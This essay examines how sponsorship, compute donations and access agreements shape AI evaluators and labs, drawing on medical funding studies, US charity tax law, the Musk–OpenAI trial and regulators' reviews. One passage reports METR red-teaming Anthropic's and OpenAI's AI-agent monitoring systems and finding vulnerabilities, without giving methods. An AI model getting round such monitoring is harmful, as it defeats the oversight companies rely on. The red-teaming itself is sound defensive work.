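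In 2026 METR said that it could not accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which includes donations an employee asks a charitable fund to make. The change makes sense, since many employees own shares whose value could fall after a damaging evaluation. But it also excludes obvious donors, because people who work on advanced AI are well paid and some of them worry about its risks. METR can afford to turn them away because it has $71 million in new commitments, but a newer evaluator might not be able to.

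### What METR's staff may say

METR keeps companies' secrets in return for access to unreleased models. It sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to the people on one project. Its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with companies and its funding as well as technical details. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

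METR staff may comment on companies using only public information. They can say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one model more capable than another. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. METR also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because people could then work out which models they do have. They are also warned against forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

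Under this rule, a METR employee who sees something alarming in an unreleased model can't mention it in an interview, or even hint at it by expressing general pessimism. The warning would have to come through METR, under whatever terms it has agreed with the company. Companies would probably share much less without such rules, and a leak could expose a product plan or a security weakness. But the public has to rely on METR to negotiate good terms for its official reports.

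These terms have improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies showed METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a good deal of private information. Some earlier arrangements required METR to submit reports to companies for approval. This time, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could still decide which of their private information it included. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response.

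However, each company could leave the project without an announcement any time before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

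METR explained, with unusual frankness, that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It did not push back on many redactions, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might do that anyway, but METR lists it among the effects of these relationships. It still stands by its conclusions.

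### Money or access

A reader commented under the report that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The same resource dependence argument helps explain Microsoft's power over OpenAI. It applies even more strongly here, because OpenAI could eventually rent compute from Amazon as well as Microsoft, while an evaluator can get an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic.

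METR has therefore given up the kind of support that is easier to replace. Foundations can provide both money and compute. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave Epoch $600,000 for its compute budget in July 2026. METR could presumably pay for many of its free tokens if it had to, but no donor can buy it access to a model that a company doesn't want to show.

Refusing money still helps. A paid evaluator may have to dismiss staff if a company ends its contract. If a company cuts off METR's access, METR loses part of its research but keeps its income, and can still test public models and work with other companies. It is also freer to say why it lost access, if its confidentiality agreements allow this. An evaluator that depends on one company for both money and models would find it much harder to object.

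Some evidence also suggests that METR publishes findings companies might not like. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from another nonprofit, also found vulnerabilities. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and the findings helped them fix the flaws. A finding that a company should not release a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

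Apollo Research, an evaluator that an Epoch co-founder started, argues for accepting payment because good evaluations are expensive and the companies creating the risks should bear the cost. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market pay, as evaluators in established industries do. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

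These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose a friendlier evaluator next time, even if no clause links payment to the result. Apollo would be safer if it had many clients and didn't depend on any one of them. There are few leading developers, so it may struggle to find enough clients.

Epoch AI's approach works best for models already on sale, which it can test without permission. The approach has become harder to maintain as Epoch has moved into testing models before release. In June 2025 Epoch was still deciding whether to do such testing, and worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. In 2026 it had early access to GPT-5.4, so it now depends on OpenAI for access as well as some of its income. Epoch disclosed the early access and OpenAI's funding alongside the results, but did not explain what it had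 agreed to in return for the access.

METR's approach seems better for judging whether an unreleased model is dangerous, where a company has the most to lose from a bad result and outsiders cannot repeat the test. But METR is still not an independent inspector, because it has to ask to see a model and cannot insist. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

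## What studies measure: sponsors' influence on research and on trust

Epoch AI and METR have written rules to keep sponsors from influencing their work, but outsiders can't see what either would have published without those sponsors. Researchers have tried to measure such influence by comparing large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored projects. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, where companies have funded research for much longer.

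All these comparisons are difficult to interpret because companies often choose to support people who already agree with them. Suppose a cloud company gives credits to ten labs that favour open models, and a year later all ten publish papers in favour of open models. The labs might have written the same papers without the credits. To measure influence, a researcher needs a good estimate of what the recipient would have done without the sponsor, and few studies have one.

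### Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67 would reach a favourable conclusion.

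The sponsored studies were more likely than the others to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Their 2017 review was still the current version in August 2026.

Newer data show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials that companies funded at least in part. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap can be much larger in other fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which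 the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher with industry funding.

None of these figures separates a sponsor's influence on results from its choice of which trials to fund. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, or compare its drug with a weak competitor. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three that others funded.

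Oostrom found that, across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials compared the same drugs, so the manufacturer's choice of a better drug or a weaker rival can't explain the difference. Oostrom also found that companies do make such choices, so simpler comparisons mix the effect of those choices with the effect of sponsorship itself. The main weakness is that sponsored trials may still differ in ways the data don't record, such as how doctors recruited patients. The sample also covers only psychiatric drugs.

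Most of the difference arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before starting it, so that others could notice if the results were never published.

A sponsor can bias the published record of AI evaluations without changing any report. METR's 2026 risk report was open to this bias because companies could withdraw from it without public notice. Publishing a list of evaluations before testing starts would make such withdrawals visible.

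### What nonprofits tell the government

Sponsors may also care about what a nonprofit says in public. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied this using the comments that anyone can submit on proposed US federal regulations and that agencies must consider. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from large companies' charitable foundations. The sample included 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received a foundation grant and commented at least once.

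Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same regulation as a company if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money the year before. They compared each pair across different years, so a lasting shared interest can't explain the increase. The pair's comments were also most alike in wording just after a gift. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final regulation was closer to the company's comment.

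Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that happen to agree with them on an upcoming issue. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time doesn't fully rule out the second explanation, because a new regulation could prompt both the gift and the comment. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can always time their gifts so precisely. Even if they can, regulators who don't know about the money will mistakenly think the nonprofit is independent of the company.

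One of their examples looks more like a change of position. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, officially without conditions, to a US association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear".

Most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with politics. An earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. But both that study and *Hall of Mirrors* rely on foundations' records. *Hall of Mirrors* leaves out gifts that come directly from a company, which are much harder to trace. Cloud companies usually provide credits and discounts directly, so a similar study of AI labs would miss most of the support that matters.

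### Company money in AI research

Studies of AI have mostly counted financial ties. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up 267 computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto. Of those whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58%, or 97% when funding as a student and any past job or internship were also counted.

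The 97% figure represents 32 of just 33 professors. Another 16 professors with ethics publications had not put enough information online to be classified. Abdalla and Abdalla's numbers also weaken the suspicion that companies were singling out ethicists. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83, also 58%, had received company grants or awards. Technology companies seem to have been funding AI researchers in general. The study did not test whether the money changed anyone's work, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence it.

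Later studies have used far larger samples. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that more than a third of the 2024 papers on natural language processing (NLP) had an author from industry. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. By their measure, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

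That does not mean company money makes research better or more influential. In medicine, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* that articles that disclosed conflicts of interest had over two and a half times as many citations as those that declared none, and concluded that drug companies seek out productive researchers. Technology companies very likely do the same. Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022, before most of the current boom, and citations don't show whether a paper's conclusions suited its funder.

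Studies of compute itself have mixed results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined more than 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, while the number of GPUs mattered less. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 NLP papers and finds that the number of GPUs had the more consistent link with citations, while total computing power explained little.

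Both studies depend on what researchers choose to report. Only about one in six papers in Hao and colleagues' sample gave the number of GPUs, and when they surveyed authors, 46% of those they could check had used more than their paper stated. Hao and colleagues also counted donated chips together with chips the researchers had paid for.

### Which questions get asked

Sponsors could influence which topics researchers study without affecting any individual result. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, medical use or copyright.

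The universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers can rarely get data on how people use released models. They also compared papers by their authors' employers rather than by their funders, so the results provide little evidence about a nonprofit that accepts a company's money or machines.

Research on social media gives a better idea of what happens when academics depend on companies for access. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie.

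Authors with these ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This could be because companies preferred questions about users' behaviour to questions about their products, or because they funded people who were already studying users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. They held strong views beforehand, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman and others, had argued that industry manipulation of this research was "well underway". But they checked the funding and employment ties by hand, and the figures don't depend on their interpretation.

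In their declaration of interests, two of the four researchers disclose that they belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money and Azure credits from Microsoft. Outsiders would probably not have known this otherwise. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public data, the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

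### How much of this applies to compute

No published study seems to isolate the effect of giving a lab compute. The medical evidence applies best to evaluators, because a drug trial and a model evaluation both test a product that the sponsor wants to sell. But the bias may be smaller for models that anyone can use, because other people can repeat the evaluation. Few people repeat a late-stage drug trial, which costs about $35 million on average, according to Oostrom. Epoch could test OpenAI's o3 within days or weeks of its release.

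The evidence is less relevant to labs such as EleutherAI and Ai2, which train their own models. EleutherAI was not judging the safety or performance of any CoreWeave product except the machines themselves. A supplier is more likely to affect which experiments such a lab can run and which chips its engineers learn to use.

A nonprofit can spend an unrestricted cash grant on staff who write to regulators, but it can't easily do that with GPU time, so a gift of compute is probably a worse way to buy public support on policy. Compute may give the sponsor more power over research, however. A donor usually can't take back a cash grant after paying it, whereas a cloud company can switch off a lab's access halfway through a project if the agreement allows it.

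Researchers could adapt some existing designs to compute:

| Design | What it rules out | A version for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same products, different funders, as in Oostrom | Sponsors backing better products | Evaluators with different funders test the same model |
| Same pair over time, as in Bertrand and colleagues | Lasting agreement between donor and recipient | Compare a lab's topics and public statements before and after it receives credits |
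| Random choice among qualified applicants | Nearly all differences between recipients and others | A supplier draws lots when too many good labs apply for credits |

Awarding credits by lottery would give the clearest answer, and a supplier that already has more good applicants than it can support would give up little by doing so. But a lottery could measure only the effects of ordinary credit programmes. No company would choose by lot which lab to back with billions of dollars, so researchers will probably still have to rely on documents and testimony to judge the effect of a deal like Microsoft's with OpenAI.

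### Whether disclosure restores trust

Some evidence suggests that readers allow for a sponsor's influence when they know about it. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the stated funder. Doctors thought less of the trials described as company-funded. Because the funder was assigned at random, differences between the trials can't explain this result, but people may react differently to real research by colleagues they know.

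Leuz and colleagues studied how disclosing company ties affects citations, using over 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Many journals tightened their disclosure rules around 2001, and some authors then revealed company ties for the first time. The researchers compared citations to these authors' earlier articles, which had no disclosures, with citations to articles by similar authors who revealed nothing. Citations to the earlier articles fell by up to 7%.

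The earlier article had not changed, so readers seem to have trusted it less because of what they had learned about its author. Something similar happened to OpenAI's o3 score when people found out who had paid for FrontierMath. But the measured penalty is modest, and it reflects the judgement of other medical researchers, who may be better than most people at allowing for conflicts of interest. The penalty was larger for less well-known researchers, which gives some support to Musk's worry in 2016 about the reputation of OpenAI, then less than a year old, but not to his figure of more than $50 million.

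Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this than if they did not, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. One explanation is that people feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning. However, an adviser in a short experiment has little reputation to lose, while a lab that published inflated results could damage its reputation for years.

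Later studies cited by Leuz and colleagues also give reason for caution about relying on disclosure. Sah and colleagues found in 2016 that disclosing a conflict can make patients trust a source more, perhaps because the disclosure seems honest or suggests expertise. In 2019 John and colleagues found that disclosure had no effect on the experts who reviewed papers for an emergency medicine journal. So although naming a sponsor is useful, it is a poor substitute for terms that keep the sponsor away from the results.

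### The groups that turned down Google

In 2021 several AI organisations decided that being associated with Google as a sponsor had become too damaging. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models. It dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, about three months later. In March the FAccT conference, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship. Its organisers told VentureBeat (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*) that keeping Google "would not be in the best interests of the community". The organisers had close ties to the dispute, since Gebru had co-founded FAccT and Mitchell was helping to run its programme. They kept Google's DeepMind as a sponsor.

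Three groups that support under-represented researchers followed with a joint statement on 10 May. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned both dismissals and that of April Christina Curley, a recruiter. They wrote that Google had set "a dangerous precedent" for what research and advocacy were permissible. They ended their sponsorship from Google until the company addressed the harm, urged it to allow research critical of its own products, and offered to meet its leaders.

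The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021) reports that Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 the previous year. It gives no figure for Black in AI. None of the three groups had turned down a corporate sponsor before.

These sums are far smaller than Microsoft's $50 million discount, but they mattered to the groups. *Queer In AI* (2023), the organisation's account of its own work, puts the loss at $20,000 a year and gives an annual income of $78,000 from corporate sponsors, $13,711 from donations and $5,000 from grants. Unlike OpenAI in 2016, Queer in AI went without its sponsor's money. Google's contribution would have added about a fifth to its total income.

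The organisation still got about 80% of its income from corporate sponsors, many of them large technology firms. In return, sponsors received short speaking slots, recruiting booths and access to the CVs of members who agreed to share them. The organisation acknowledged that this might call its independence into question. It had been raising more from donations, but many of its members were students or early in their careers and could not give much.

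Luke Stark, a researcher at Western University in Canada, also declined a Google award because of Gebru's dismissal. CNN Business' *Google wants to give researchers money* reports that Stark could decline it because Stark's department had enough funding and the award would only have paid for extra research. Stark said many others could not afford to refuse.

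## What charity, tax and competition law allow

Queer in AI could legally take Google's money and give its sponsors something in return. Most conditions that companies attach to their support are legal, but a US charity may owe tax on what it does for a sponsor. A state attorney general can sue if a charity uses its assets for the wrong purpose, and a competition authority may intervene if a supplier gains too much control over a lab.

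### Thanking a sponsor and advertising for one

US charities generally pay no income tax on donations or on income from work that serves their purpose. They pay tax on profits from an unrelated business they regularly carry on, such as selling advertising. Sponsorship was hard to classify because the company gets publicity whether its payment counts as a donation or as an advertising fee. In 1997 Congress added section 513(i) to the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts "qualified sponsorship payments". These are payments from a business with no arrangement or expectation that it will get a substantial benefit in return, other than the charity using or acknowledging its name, logo or products.

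The IRS, the US tax authority, says in *Advertising or qualified sponsorship payments?* that a charity may acknowledge a sponsor by showing its logo, listing its products and describing them neutrally. Praise, comparisons, prices, endorsements and encouragement to buy are all advertising, and a message that combines any of these with thanks counts entirely as advertising. Under these rules, a charity could probably thank CoreWeave very loudly, as EleutherAI promised to do in 2021, but saying that CoreWeave's GPUs were faster than Amazon's would be advertising.

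A similar distinction applies to exclusivity. A charity can call a company its exclusive sponsor without giving it a substantial benefit. But if the charity agrees to keep competitors' products out of its activities, the company becomes an exclusive provider, which is normally a substantial benefit. Accepting credits that work on only one cloud probably doesn't make the cloud company an exclusive provider, since the charity can still rent machines elsewhere.

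Treasury Regulation 1.513-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), covers compute as well as cash, because a sponsor's payment can consist of money, property or services. The charity can ignore benefits to the sponsor if their total value is no more than 2% of the payment. If they are worth more, their whole value counts, not just the excess. In an IRS example, a soft drink brand pays $10,000 to sponsor an event and receives exclusive sales rights worth $1,000, so only $9,000 is a qualified sponsorship payment.

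Because the limit is a percentage of the payment, larger sponsors can receive more advertising without affecting the exemption. A company that gave $50 million could receive $1 million worth, while one that gave $20,000 could receive only $400 worth.

Charities usually have to show broad public support to avoid the stricter rules for private foundations. Under the regulation, qualified sponsorship in money or property counts towards that support, but sponsorship in services does not. Donated chips are property, but time on a company's cloud is probably a service, so a lab that relies mainly on cloud credits may find it harder to show enough public support.

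### The 2016 promotion clause as a worked example

Microsoft dropped the promotion clause from its 2016 draft, so the IRS never had to decide how to treat it. The example below only illustrates how the rule might have applied, assuming Microsoft's $50 million discount counted as a donated service.

| Term in the draft | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI evangelizes CNTK, Azure Batch and HDInsight | Advertising, because it is an endorsement |
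| OpenAI evangelizes Azure as its preferred public cloud | Advertising, but not an exclusive-provider term, because OpenAI could still use other clouds |
| OpenAI evaluates Microsoft's products and suggests improvements | A service to the sponsor, and so a return benefit |
| Joint press release and stage appearance | Acknowledgement if neutral, advertising if OpenAI praises Azure |

Spread over three years, the discount was about $16.7 million a year, so OpenAI could have ignored benefits worth up to about $333,000 a year. The promotion and feedback were probably worth more than that to a company willing to lose $15 million on the deal. If they were worth the full $15 million, the other $35 million would still have been a qualified sponsorship payment, and OpenAI would have had to check whether it owed tax on the $15 million under the ordinary rules for unrelated business income.

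OpenAI might have owed no tax. The nonprofit law firm Adler & Colvin's *Corporate Sponsorship Frequently Asked Questions* points out that many charities hold events too rarely for them to count as a regular business. OpenAI would have had a weaker case, because a three-year duty to promote Azure looks more regular than an annual dinner. At the top federal corporate rate of the time, 35%, the tax would have been at most $5.25 million, or $1.75 million a year. That is small beside a $50 million discount, but OpenAI would have had to pay it in cash, even though it received the discount as computing time.

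OpenAI would also have needed a credible estimate of what the promotion was worth. If a charity cannot show that a payment exceeds the value of what the sponsor gets, no part of the payment qualifies.

Removing the clause left some questions open, because an expectation of promotion can count even without a written duty to provide it. Nadella testified that Microsoft had hoped for a marketing benefit, and OpenAI wrote in November 2016 that Azure had impressed it, which is more than a neutral description. The IRS might have treated that praise as advertising if it found that both sides had expected it. Microsoft's own post urging customers to choose Azure, as OpenAI had done, would normally fall outside the rule, which does not cover a sponsor's independent actions. But a contractual right to use OpenAI's name or logo could have been a return benefit, and an example in the Code of Federal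 Regulations treats an endorsement on a drug company's website as advertising.

At worst, then, the promotion clause would have led to a tax bill. The sponsorship rule does not require a charity to tell its audience about the deal, so OpenAI could have paid the tax and kept recommending CNTK without telling researchers why.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Charity law limits what an organisation can do with its assets. Whoever holds property in a charitable trust must use it for the trust's public purpose, though a sponsor may still benefit. The IRS once ruled that a replica of an early American village could keep its tax exemption even though it bore the name of the company that had given the land and much of the money. It found the company's benefits "merely incidental". An exclusive licence to a lab's main invention would be harder to describe as incidental.

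The public cannot easily sue on its own behalf, so state attorneys general do most of the enforcement of charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts in the state, including out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets there. Donors generally have much weaker rights after making a gift, unless they attached conditions to it.

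Musk therefore had to show that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and that the two men had breached it. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had aided the breach. According to GeekWire, he sought up to $134 billion, which he said he would give to charity, though the judge questioned how his side had calculated the damages. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, puts the amount at $150 billion and adds that he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

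### What Microsoft's technology chief asked about the donors

The claim against Microsoft depended partly on what the company knew before it invested. On 7 March 2018 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in an email about OpenAI's commercial plans that he wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that the donors had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

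Scott explained the email in court on 13 May 2026. According to GeekWire, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI even had the standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising bigger questions about its mission. He was worried that the talks would distract Microsoft. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, rather than Musk. Later in 2018, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board.

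That would have reassured him about Hoffman, but not about the other donors. His explanation also only partly fits the email, because he had written about what the donors could have wanted "ideologically", which sounds like a question about the mission. Still, he was wondering about a possible conflict, which isn't the same as knowing that OpenAI was breaking a trust.

Musk's lawyer asked Scott whether Microsoft had specifically checked that the investment complied with nonprofit law. Scott did not know, because others had handled the legal work. Microsoft said it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurance that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights. Michael Wetter testified that the company's checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk".

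### A claim that came too late

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for his claims, so they did not have to decide what Scott meant. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk filed the case in August 2024, so the limitation period reached back to about August 2021. The Daily Journal reports that he dated the completed breach, or at least his knowledge of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. He had also written publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which made it harder to argue that he realised this only later.

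The jury decided only that Musk sued too late. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was right that the question of the charitable trust remains open, and he said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

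The time limit is a particular problem for donors who object to a sponsor's growing influence. Microsoft gained its rights over OpenAI in several steps, and if a donor waits until the change is unmistakable, the time limit may have started with a much earlier step.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California changed more at OpenAI without a trial than Musk did. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After both offices intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent over a year on the review and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had "secured concessions" on charitable assets and safety and would not oppose the new plan in court.

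The conditions appear in Delaware's announcement and in an agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October. The main ones are:

- **Control.** The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It must approve any sale of the company, any change to its mission and most new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
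- **Power to stop a release.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even if it meets OpenAI's risk limits. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- **Separate directors.** Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
- **Free support.** The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge.
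- **Notice.** The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute.

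If the sponsor and the nonprofit disagree about what free support the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This reverses the usual relationship, in which a lab that depends on donated compute can seldom overrule its supplier.

After OpenAI's planned stock market listing, new shareholders could take over the choice of directors only if the nonprofit agreed and California had three weeks' notice to examine the change. The agreement gives California no explicit veto, so the state would probably have to go to court to stop a change it opposed.

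The separation between the two boards is much weaker, since all but two of the nonprofit's directors may also be directors of the company they are supposed to supervise. They must take annual training on their duties to the mission, but the company's compliance chief will help to provide it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Its board tried to do so in November 2023 by dismissing Altman but failed within days, which supports Weissman's doubts about whether the nonprofit can use its legal powers.

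None of the published conditions mentions cloud suppliers. Even if the nonprofit appoints every director, the company could still sign an exclusive compute contract, like the one it signed in 2019, without notifying California.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

Competition authorities look at how such contracts affect rivals and customers, not at whether a nonprofit keeps to its mission. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Much of the evidence is redacted, and the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers can't always tell which one.

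The staff found that the AI developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested by then. One cloud company said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but documents from several of the companies suggested that they linked the two. Another cloud company noted that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. Such an investment can therefore be less risky for the cloud company than its size suggests.

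Under other terms, one developer effectively could not release a new model directly to customers before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on a partner's output.

Later deals have included milder forms of the promotion clause. One contract provided for the developer to describe the investor as its primary cloud provider, and at least one pair of companies negotiated how they would use each other's brands. OpenAI had already called Azure its primary cloud platform in 2016, after refusing to accept a duty to promote it.

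Changing cloud providers was also slow. The staff inferred from changes in OpenAI's public code that the lab was still moving its systems to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after Microsoft's first investment.

The partnerships may also have made compute scarcer for everyone else. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU time but could not commit to long contracts. A small nonprofit has similar needs and usually less money. The staff did not know whether the shortage had continued.

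The FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. They wrote that the effect on competition would depend on facts they had not gathered, such as whether other developers and cloud companies had good substitutes. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release on the study that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners partly dissented. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair days later. The study was useful mainly because it published terms that had been private.

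### Why the UK authority could not act

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further and asked whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. Under UK law this does not require one company to buy the other. The CMA recognises three levels of control:

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Significantly affect the company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals |
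| De facto control | Determine that policy in practice |
| Controlling interest | Control the company legally, usually through a majority of votes |

The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor from one level of influence or control over a company to a higher one, if the company's UK turnover or the two companies' combined market share is large enough. It considers that supplying compute could by itself give influence or control, especially when the supply is exclusive. A supply contract could therefore bring a cloud company under merger law even if the cloud company had no votes in the lab.

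Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not think the deal worth investigating then, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. The CMA normally has four months to act once a deal is complete and the important facts are known. By the time OpenAI mattered to British customers, the CMA could no longer review how Microsoft gained material influence, and had to show that Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

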